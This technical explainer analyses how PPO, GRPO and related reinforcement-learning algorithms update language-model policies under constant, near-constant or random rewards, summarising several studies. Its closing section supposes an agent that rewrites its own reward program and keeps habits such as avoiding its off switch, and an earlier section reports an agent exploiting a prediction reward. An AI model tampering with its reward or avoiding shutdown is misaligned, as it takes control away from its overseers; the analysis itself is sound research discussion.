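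Even a clear improvement would not have shown that normalization was the cause, because skipping a batch also stops the critic from learning on it. In the runs with the two schedules, a second agent also chose many of the actions early in training, so the data did not always come from the policy being trained. As shown earlier, such a mismatch can cause drift by itself.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues suggest that normalization and PPO's clipping cause unexpected changes in language models trained on random rewards.

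### Adam rescales the gradients again

Removing advantage normalization doesn't guarantee that small advantages produce small updates. Most PPO implementations pass their gradients to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately. For a parameter with gradient $g$, Adam keeps a moving average $m$ of the gradient and a moving average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

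It then changes the parameter by $\eta\,m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon')$, where $\epsilon'$ is another small constant. It also applies a correction in the first few updates, which doesn't matter here. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

If the gradient $g$ stays constant for a long time, $m$ approaches $g$ and $\sqrt v$ approaches $|g|$, so the step size approaches $\eta$ whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. If the gradients are pure noise with standard deviation $s$, the size of $m$ is typically $s\sqrt{0.1/1.9} \approx 0.23s$ and $\sqrt v$ is about $s$, so a typical step is about $0.23\eta$ regardless of $s$.

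This rescaling responds much more slowly than advantage normalization, which acts on each minibatch. If gradients suddenly become 1,000 times smaller, $v$ has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes about 13,800 updates. Until then, the steps are smaller than usual. The small test by Qi and colleagues had 6,000 policy updates, during which $\sqrt v$ can fall by a factor of at most about 20. Raw advantages can therefore make updates smaller for thousands of steps, even with Adam.

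The constant $\epsilon'$ eventually limits the rescaling. The ICLR Blog Track guide notes that OpenAI's PPO code sets it to $10^{-5}$, while PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$. With the larger value, a steady gradient of $10^{-5}$ produces half a normal step, and one of $10^{-7}$ produces about 1 percent of one. OpenAI's code also limits the length of the whole gradient to 0.5, but this only affects large gradients.

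Adam can't compensate for a prompt's nearly constant reward if the rest of the batch has varied rewards. Razin and colleagues remark that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompt's contribution remains negligible next to the others. Learning was slow in their experiments, described earlier, even though they used Adam.

Advantage normalization has the same limitation. Suppose half the advantages in a batch are 0.5 or −0.5 and the other half are 0.001 or −0.001, with both signs equally common. The standard deviation is about 0.354, so the large advantages become about 1.41 and the small ones about 0.003. Normalization makes critic error full-sized when returns are nearly constant across the whole batch, but not when such returns are a small part of it.

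### Leftover momentum

Suppose that the gradients become exactly zero, for example because all the advantages in every batch are now identical. Adam still has an average of earlier gradients in $m$, so it continues to change the parameters. After $k$ updates with zero gradient, $m$ has shrunk to $0.9^k$ of its last value. If we ignore the much slower change in $v$, the remaining steps add up to

$$(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) \times \text{last step} = \frac{0.9}{1-0.9}\times\text{last step} = 9 \times \text{last step}$$

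The decline in $v$ makes the later steps slightly larger, which raises the total to about 9.05. About half of the movement happens in the first seven updates, and less than 1 percent of it is left after 44 updates.

If the last step raised the gap between the logits of A and B by 0.01, the leftover momentum raises it by roughly another 0.09, which would take the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.52. When the earlier gradients were only noise, the last step is typically $0.23\eta$ per parameter, so the leftover momentum moves each parameter by about $2\eta$ in a random direction.

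This happens only if the training program keeps calling Adam with zero gradients. If it skips these updates, as Huang and Ontañón's did, Adam keeps its stored momentum until the next update. Other terms, such as entropy bonuses, KL penalties and weight decay, can also keep the gradients or the parameters from settling.

Training the critic can also change the policy. In OpenAI's PPO code, the policy and the critic share most of their network by default, and one optimizer trains both. If every return is 100 and the critic predicts 90 for every sample, the normalized advantages are exactly zero, but the critic still has an error of 10 to correct. Correcting it changes the shared layers, which can change the policy's logits even though the policy part of the gradient is zero. With separate networks, the same correction would change only the critic.

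## What happens in language-model training when all answers to a prompt score the same?

GRPO, which has no critic, normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. The model writes a group of $n$ answers, often 8, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$, which applies to every token in it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant, such as $10^{-6}$. The numerator is the earlier leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(n-1)/n$. The division distinguishes GRPO from the leave-one-out method.

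If all eight answers get the same score, whether 1, 0 or 0.3, every numerator is exactly 0, and so is every advantage. A prompt that the model always solves or always fails therefore contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

However, equal scores in one group don't prove that the model always solves or always fails the prompt. If it answers correctly 90 percent of the time, all eight answers are correct in about 43 percent of groups. At 99 percent, all eight are correct in about 92 percent of groups. Likewise, if the model is right only 1 percent of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about 92 percent of groups.

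The model's answers to such a prompt can still change through updates from other prompts, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and any bonus for varied answers, none of which depend on the rewards for that prompt.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks, and sorted the prompts by how much the reward varied between answers. The gradient from the reward grew with this variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the bonus was about the same for all prompts. They argue that when the answers to a prompt get nearly equal rewards, the penalty and bonus push the model towards "template collapse", in which its reasoning still varies from one answer to the next but hardly depends on the prompt. They also found that as the policy improved, more prompts had answers with equal rewards.

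### One answer in eight

Suppose seven answers score 1.000 and one scores 0.999. The mean is 0.999875, so the lower-scoring answer is 0.000875 below it and the others are 0.000125 above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.00033, gives the lower-scoring answer an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38.

If the odd answer had scored 0 instead of 0.999, the advantages would have been the same. As in the PPO examples, the size of the gap cancels unless it is close to $\epsilon$. (Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when it computes the variance, which gives −2.47 and +0.35.)

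PPO divides all advantages in a batch by the same number, so a few nearly equal returns keep their small advantages as long as the rest of the batch varies. GRPO uses a separate divisor for each prompt, so a prompt whose rewards differ by 0.001 affects the model's update about as much as one whose rewards differ by 1.

This may be useful if the gap reflects a real difference. In the two-action example, suppose the reward is 1.000 for A and 0.999 for B, both actions are equally likely, the learning rate is 0.1 and the groups are large. The average change in $\theta$ is 0.05 per update with the division and 0.000025 without it. But if the gap is noise unrelated to the answers, the average update is zero and the division only makes individual updates noisier.

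### Noise stretched to full size

Wang, Gui and colleagues proved a lower limit on this noise. They split the reward for an answer into its true average and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $v$ be the total variance of the reward across answers to one prompt, including the noise. If $g$ is the true average gradient after normalization, $\hat g$ is the estimate from $n$ answers and $s$ is the score function, then

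$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac1n\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The ratio $\sigma^2/v$ is about 0.01 if the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, and rises to 0.99 if that standard deviation shrinks to 0.001. The ratio cannot exceed 1, because $v$ includes the noise. At a ratio of 1, the right-hand side equals the variance of REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline.

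When rewards have no noise, the lower limit is zero, so the inequality is uninformative. The proof also assumes that the algorithm divides by the exact standard deviation, whereas GRPO estimates it from a handful of answers. The measurements in *RAGEN-2* don't settle how large the noise is in practice, because the paper describes the reward gradient at near-zero variance as substantial in one place and nearly vanishing in another.

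In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries and documents so that a search engine would match them better. The value of one rewritten document depends on how the model rewrites the queries and all the other documents. There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers scored each rewrite by averaging search results over random combinations.

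This left a variance of about 0.00001 in the rewards, or a standard deviation of about 0.003. Such small errors would hardly matter in most algorithms, but when all rewrites of a text were equally good, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled the leftover variance up to 1. The rewrites then received essentially random advantages, which Liu, Li and colleagues blame for the failure of training.

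They solved this by subtracting the group mean without dividing. On the NFCorpus dataset, with a keyword-based search engine, the search-quality score rose from 0.363 for the untrained model to 0.403 after training. They also had to rescale the advantages for queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents, because irrelevant documents would otherwise have dominated the updates. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to removing the divisor alone.

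### A small reward for prediction

Small differences can also come from an extra reward that the developer adds on purpose. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent received 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing, minus a small penalty for invalid actions.

Successes are rare early in training, so Wang also rewarded the agent for predicting what it would observe next. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode, the increases and decreases largely cancel, so the prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

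Now suppose that every attempt in a group fails. Let $C$ be the reward for failure, $s_i$ the total change in prediction score during attempt $i$, and $\lambda$ the factor that the developer sets to 0.1. The total reward is $C+\lambda s_i$. If we ignore $\epsilon$ and the penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

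Both $C$ and $\lambda$ cancel, so making the prediction reward ten times smaller doesn't weaken its effect, whether every attempt in the group fails or every attempt succeeds. This holds as long as that reward still varies much more than the penalty and $\epsilon$.

Wang tested this with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in all-fail groups reached magnitudes of about 7 to 9, with no trend across the three values, and the success rate ended at 1 percent or less each time. Advantages this large would be impossible with only four rewards per group, but Wang's software normalized over the individual steps of all four attempts, which gave up to 200 rewards per group.

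The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34 percent, then fell to zero by training step 85. In the end, the agent predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises wouldn't just stay in a dark room. Wang attributes this collapse to a feedback loop. The stretched prediction reward favours familiar, predictable situations, so the agent succeeds less often. This leads to more all-fail groups, in which only prediction matters.

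Wang then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Prediction reward | Division by standard deviation | All-fail groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 1.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 51.6% |
| No | No | Kept | 52.6% |

Removing only the division restored the agent to the level of ordinary GRPO. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but the agent performed about 10 points worse. This may be because the filter discarded 23 to 77 percent of the data at each step and the prediction reward still affected the remaining groups.

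### What happens when the small reward saturates

Once every attempt in a group earns the same prediction reward, the $s_i$ are all equal and contribute nothing to the advantages. Wang calls this saturation, and concludes that the danger of an extra reward depends on how long it keeps varying within groups, not on its size. If the penalty for invalid actions still varies, the division magnifies that penalty instead.

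In the collapsed runs, every prediction was right and every attempt failed, so saturation left the agent with almost nothing to learn from. Wang tried 120 more training steps, gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero, and in another run removed the division after the collapse, but none of these led to recovery. The nearly constant reward did stop the agent from improving, but with the task reward at its minimum rather than its maximum.

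A different extra reward saturated without doing harm. Wang rewarded an agent for its self-reported confidence, which an agent can easily inflate. The reports stopped varying within groups, so the division had no differences to amplify. The agent finished at 49.5 percent, the same as with no extra reward.

Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The success rate fell to 23.4 percent but never stayed at zero. Stretched noise was harmful, but the complete collapse also required a reward that the agent could raise without doing the task. Not every stretched reward causes a collapse. The agents without a prediction reward learned normally, even though they had the same penalty for invalid actions, the same division and many all-fail groups early in training.

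*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* is a preprint by a single independent author, and most of its comparisons use one run per version and a quarter of the usual training budget. Each final success rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the differences between 49.5, 51.6 and 52.6 percent are too small to be meaningful. The collapse is much larger than this error, and it recurred at three model sizes and three group sizes.

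At least one prediction that Wang recorded before the runs finished was wrong. Wang expected the largest model to collapse last, but it collapsed before the middle one. The division is not the only possible cause of such a collapse. When Wang used supervised learning, with no prediction reward, to train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict observations, two of three runs also fell to zero.

### The case for dividing

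Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, arguing that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. For pass/fail rewards with success probability $p$, the average GRPO gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. They prove that the curvature of the expected reward (how quickly its gradient changes with the parameters) is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. When $p(1-p)$ is small, the curvature is therefore low, so the algorithm can take larger steps without overshooting, and the division provides them.

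Their theory guarantees faster convergence with the division than without it if the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over all prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For pass/fail rewards, this standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was about 0.19 by the end. The proof assumes a simple model with exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between questions. In real training, gradients from different questions became increasingly similar, so the assumption of no interference gradually failed.

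The experiments partly support the argument. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with and without the division. The two versions performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

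This defence and the failures above concern different kinds of reward. With eight pass/fail answers, the standard deviation is either 0 or between 0.33 and 0.5. When it isn't 0, dividing by it multiplies the centred rewards by a factor of 2 to about 3, so one prompt gains at most about 1.5 times the weight of another. With scores of 0.999 and 1.000, the factor is about 3,000. Automatic pass/fail checks also have little or no noise, while scores from reward models and averages over random combinations are noisy.

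In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each reward as a true value plus noise. They point out that dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, however much of it is noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary user requests, using a reward model that gives finely graded scores. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its answers with another model's, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a creative-writing test. On mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards, removing it made little difference.

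### Dropping or sharing the divisor

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example with scores of 0.999 and 1.000, the advantages are then −0.000875 and 0.000125. The change is meant to remove a "difficulty bias", the extra weight that the division gives to prompts the model almost always solves or almost always fails. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, also recommends dropping the division when rewards are highly concentrated, as on easy training problems.

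Dropping the divisor, like putting a floor under it, slows learning when the differences in reward are small but real. The results are also less consistent than the failures above suggest. In a separate evaluation of 140 household tasks, Wang found that an agent without a prediction reward completed 57.9 percent when its training omitted the division and 42.9 percent when its training included it. In *RAGEN-2*, by contrast, Dr. GRPO reached a peak success rate of 23.2 percent on FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, compared with 70.9 percent for GRPO. On three other tasks, the two were within one percentage point of each other.

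A batch-level divisor is a compromise, but its effect depends largely on which mean the algorithm subtracts. REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation, so it has the same problem as a single running average for all prompts. If half the batch is correct answers to an easy prompt and half is wrong answers to a hard one, every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1.

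Liu, Li and colleagues tried REINFORCE++ after GRPO had failed, but the advantages it computed mostly reflected how hard each query was. With one of their two search engines, the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

Liu, Liu and colleagues instead subtract the group mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Answers in groups with equal scores then get advantages of exactly zero again, and tiny score differences produce tiny advantages as long as other prompts in the batch have varied rewards. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.35, for example, the one answer that scored 0.999 gets an advantage of −0.0025. Together with a change in how the loss averages over tokens, this method outperformed GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks. As in PPO, dividing by the batch's standard deviation does not keep tiny differences small if rewards are nearly constant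 across the whole batch.

### Filtering equal-score prompts

DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and samples more prompts to fill the batch. The discarded groups had zero advantages anyway, so the main benefit is that each batch contains more prompts the model can learn from.

Wang, Gui and colleagues also filter out groups whose rewards are nearly equal. They rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for, say, 90 percent of the total variance. To test whether variance matters, they trained four models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1 percent of puzzles, compared with 11.0 percent for the one trained on the lowest-variance quarter.

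With GRPO, the filter raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 percent but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9 to 67.9 percent. With Dr. GRPO, it added less than one point on average over four tasks. We would expect this if groups with nearly equal scores harm training mainly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, although other differences between the algorithms could also explain it.

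Luck also makes rewards vary, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee a useful signal. On FrozenLake, random slips can decide whether an attempt succeeds. When Wang, Gui and colleagues raised this randomness to between 80 and 100 percent, the advantage of filtering disappeared.

A filter applied after the model has answered still wastes the computation used to generate the discarded answers. Ge and colleagues avoid much of this waste by keeping a running estimate of the standard deviation of each question's scores and sampling questions in proportion to that estimate, so training rarely returns to solved questions. On the largely solved training set, where the division made no difference, this method had a small lead, especially early in training.

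### Adding a signal when every answer fails

None of these filters helps the model learn from a prompt that it never solves. Wang's prediction reward was one attempt to provide a training signal on such prompts, and the study includes several others. The agent's final success rate was 28.1 percent when it earned a reward for improving its predictions, and 31.2 percent when the software normalized the prediction reward separately and capped its influence, both well below the 49.5 percent of ordinary GRPO.

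Adding supervised training on the next observation to GRPO seemed to work better for the 4-billion-parameter model, with an average of 60.9 percent over three runs. But when Wang replaced the correct observations with shuffled ones or random words, the average was higher, at 66.2 percent over six runs. The extra training apparently helped for some reason other than teaching the agent about its environment.

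## Do policies stay put when reward carries no information?

Researchers have seldom trained language models on constant reward, but several teams have trained them on random reward, usually by tossing a coin for each answer. Because the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the average policy gradient is zero, as it is with constant reward. Individual updates are not zero, however, because rewards within a group almost always differ. With 16 answers per group, all the coins land the same way in only about one group in 33,000. If eight answers are rewarded and eight are not, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The policy therefore gets full-sized updates that contain no information about which answers are better.

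### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. With coin-toss rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

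The Qwen model often wrote Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code. About 61 percent of those answers were correct, compared with at most 35 percent of the answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent. The policy had changed a great deal, and accuracy rose partly because writing code happened to help. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent.

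Shao and colleagues also ran a control with constant reward. They varied the probability that an answer received a reward of 1, and at a probability of 0 the model did not change. They did not test a constant reward of 1, but GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages would also have been zero. The training used no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no entropy bonus, so neither could move the policy.

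When answers were rewarded with probability 0.001, the reward was almost constant, but the model still improved by a similar amount. Each training step used 64 prompts with a group of 16 answers each, so on average only about one group per step contained a rewarded answer. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rewarded answer in such a group an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26.

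### Which algorithms stay flat

Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with leave-one-out REINFORCE and with REBEL. REBEL takes two answers to the same prompt and uses regression to fit the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are random, this difference averages zero for every pair, so with enough data the best fit leaves the policy unchanged.

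PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. These differences could be noise, so Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit whose arms had the same expected reward. GRPO favoured whichever arm was more likely to be chosen at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not.

Flat accuracy doesn't prove that a policy stayed the same, because a model can change how it writes, or which problems it solves, without changing its overall score. Under random rewards, leave-one-out REINFORCE still makes nonzero updates, so the policy can drift, as it does with plain REINFORCE under constant reward.

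### How clipping can favour the likelier action

GRPO usually takes several steps on each batch and clips its objective, as PPO does. If $\rho$ is a sampled action's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the batch, and $A$ is the advantage, both algorithms maximize the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces values outside the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. A sample therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its action's probability has risen by more than 20 percent, if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20 percent, if its advantage is negative.

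Shao and colleagues worked out how clipping affects updates when advantages are random. Between the clipping limits, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above the upper limit, only negative advantages affect the update, so on average it lowers the action's probability. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages affect it, so on average it raises the probability. They assume that the advantages are independent of the current policy, which may not be true if the algorithm uses the same answer for several steps.

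Clipping pulls the policy back towards where it was when the batch was collected. This can still favour the more likely action, because the limits are proportional to each action's probability. Suppose the two-action policy starts the batch with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The limits for B are 0.16 and 0.24. If random updates lower $\theta$ by 0.25, B's probability rises to 0.243, above its upper limit. If they raise $\theta$ by 0.25, B's probability falls to 0.163, still within the limits. Clipping therefore reverses part of the move towards B but none of the equally large move towards A.

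With advantages of +1 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the average change in $\theta$ after the move towards B is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.757 \times 0.243 \approx 0.009$ in favour of A. The next batch starts from the new policy, so these small changes can accumulate. If both actions start at 0.5, the effect is the same in both directions, so neither action gains on average.

Shao and colleagues then trained the model without clipping. In the comparison they plotted, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed about the same without it. But when they deleted the clipping term from the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. They also avoided clipping by taking only one update per batch, and accuracy stayed stable. These runs made an eighth as many updates, so they also had less opportunity to drift.

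### Entropy with and without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, clipping limit and 16 answers per prompt, but reached a different conclusion. Accuracy could decline with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in training.

In the same study, entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For two actions, entropy is 0 when one action is certain and about 0.69 at even odds.

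Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. They calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times larger than the correction from upper clipping. This does not rule out clipping as the explanation, because the unclipped part averages zero while a bias can accumulate. If a bias were one seventeenth the size of the noise and always pointed the same way, its total would match the noise's after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates.

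*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the two clipping limits separately. The actions that reach either limit tend to be rare. The upper limit stops their probability from rising further, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit stops it from falling further, which raises entropy. Both results depend on conditions that can fail but held in the paper's measurements on two small models.

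With both limits at 20 percent, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Tightening the lower limit could cancel the decline. Entropy therefore drifts in models other than Qwen, although in Shao and colleagues' experiments the large accuracy gains occurred mostly in Qwen models.

Clipping does not explain why entropy rose when Chen and colleagues removed it. For small steps, they derived the average change in entropy $H$ from one unclipped update:

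$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -c\,\Phi\,\eta^2$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that depends on the group size, and $\Phi$ depends on how uneven the policy is. If there are two actions and one has probability $\beta$, then

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The average change in entropy is zero when $\beta$ is about 0.176 or 0.824, negative between these values, and positive outside them. A confident policy therefore tends to become less confident, which fits the unclipped runs.

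The formula assumes an exponentiated update, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(learning rate × estimated advantage). The estimate divides a sampled action's advantage by its probability, so this is the natural policy gradient rule discussed earlier, not plain REINFORCE.

For two actions, however, we can derive the same thresholds for plain REINFORCE. Both plain REINFORCE and the exponentiated update leave the average gap between the logits unchanged, so the sign of the average entropy change depends only on the curvature of entropy as a function of that gap. With advantages of +1 or −1, the average entropy change per sample is $-2\eta^2[\beta(1-\beta)]^2\,\Phi$ for plain REINFORCE and $-\tfrac12\eta^2\,\Phi$ for the exponentiated update. At a probability of $\beta = 0.99$, plain REINFORCE changes entropy about 2,500 times more slowly at the same learning rate.

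### Clipping, contamination or model strength

The cause of the gains in accuracy was still disputed in late 2026. Shao and colleagues presented clipping bias as a conjecture in 2025, but as a finding in the abstract of their February 2026 revision. Chen and colleagues' results contradict that explanation. The two groups used different prompts, which may matter, since Shao and colleagues found that the model's initial accuracy depended heavily on the prompt and could improve even with irrelevant placeholder text.

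Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to the size of the reported gains. They argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since neither requires training.

The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. Random updates might then only make it more likely to recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training cutoff, the rewards that did not use correct answers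 changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues instead argue that stronger models benefit more. In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. This is weak evidence against contamination as the explanation, because they say that Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

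Their theory measures how much of the advantage due to correct answers is lost when rewards are random. With $n$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the average loss is $n(G-n)/G$. For a group of 16, this is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less, but the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct. The loss always equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would provide, so the average push towards correct answers is zero. The theory can help explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why random rewards would improve those models on average.

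Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the sampled answers could explain the difference between models. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more specialized data. Each version generated answers to newly made arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both versions on each set of answers, with identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination:

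| Source of the answers | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so differences in the sampled answers cannot fully explain the result. Leaked test answers are also unlikely to explain gains on newly generated problems. Mao and colleagues propose that random updates can bring out abilities that a model already has but rarely uses.

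Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

Random rewards changed the policies of twelve later versions of OLMo-2, but often did not improve their answers. The average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. The best runs are a misleading guide to what to expect, because choosing them requires the correct answers.

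In other experiments, policies did not improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$, the useful signal is proportional to $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A checker that decides by coin toss has both rates at one half, so $J$ is zero. In the survey, code-generation experiments with $J = 0$ showed no learning, and neither did a mathematics experiment that reversed the rewards for half of the questions.

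### From random to constant reward

Shao and colleagues directly tested constant reward under GRPO in a control run, and the model did not change. The other random-reward runs more closely resemble REINFORCE without a baseline. In the two-action example, random advantages of +1 and −1 leave the gap between the logits unchanged on average, and the variance of the change is the same as with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline. The entropy formula for plain REINFORCE therefore applies to both cases.

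When the algorithm has a critic, random rewards are a poor guide to how long updates last under constant reward. With constant reward, the critic can learn to predict the reward exactly, and the raw advantages can shrink to zero. If a coin flip sets each reward to 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and every reward still differs from it by 0.5.

Clipping also has a different effect when every advantage has the same sign. Suppose a PPO critic underestimates every return by 1 and the algorithm does not normalize advantages. Every advantage is then +1, so only the upper limit can have an effect. In the earlier example, where B's probability had risen to 0.243, the average change in $\theta$ towards A would be about 0.018, twice as large as with random advantages. If the critic overestimated every return, only the lower limit could have an effect. Based on Park and colleagues' analysis, we would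 expect clipping to lower entropy in the first case and raise it in the second.

A mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can have a similar effect. According to *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), adding the same constant to every advantage raises or lowers entropy depending on whether the sampler is more or less concentrated than the policy. As shown earlier, a constant advantage of +1 makes the policy drift towards the sampler, so a more concentrated sampler lowers entropy. A constant advantage of −1 has the opposite effect.

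## What would an agent that pins its own reward go on doing?

An agent that holds its own reward at the maximum may stop learning, but that doesn't make it stop acting. A zero update only means that the next action comes from the same parameters.

Most deployed language models already work this way. Developers usually freeze the parameters before release, and the model answers questions without learning from them. A frozen policy can still pick different actions in different states, and it can respond to recent events if its input includes a record of them. If an agent had learned to answer messages and keep away from its off switch, it would continue to do both after the updates stopped.

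### Maximal reward whatever the agent does

Suppose an agent permanently replaces its reward program so that every later action earns 1. With GRPO or a leave-one-out baseline, the policy gradient is zero from the first batch, and the agent keeps its existing habits. Without a baseline, its habits drift at random. With normalized advantages, leftover critic error can also change them.

A critic's estimate also takes time to adjust. Suppose the agent used to earn 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so the critic's estimate is 30 when the agent takes control of its reward. The correct value is now 100. The TD error starts at $1 + 0.99 \times 30 - 30 = 0.7$ and stays positive until the critic has adjusted. During that time, every action becomes more likely just because the agent took it. With one-step TD learning and both learning rates at 0.1, $\theta$ typically moves by up to about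 0.8. An action that the agent used to choose half the time could end up with a probability of 69 or 31 percent, depending only on what the agent happened to do after taking control.

Once every action earns a reward of 1, the agent gains nothing by tampering again, so its tendency to tamper persists or drifts like any other. But training often runs in episodes, and each new episode may restore the original reward program, in which case the agent has to tamper again to get the maximum reward.

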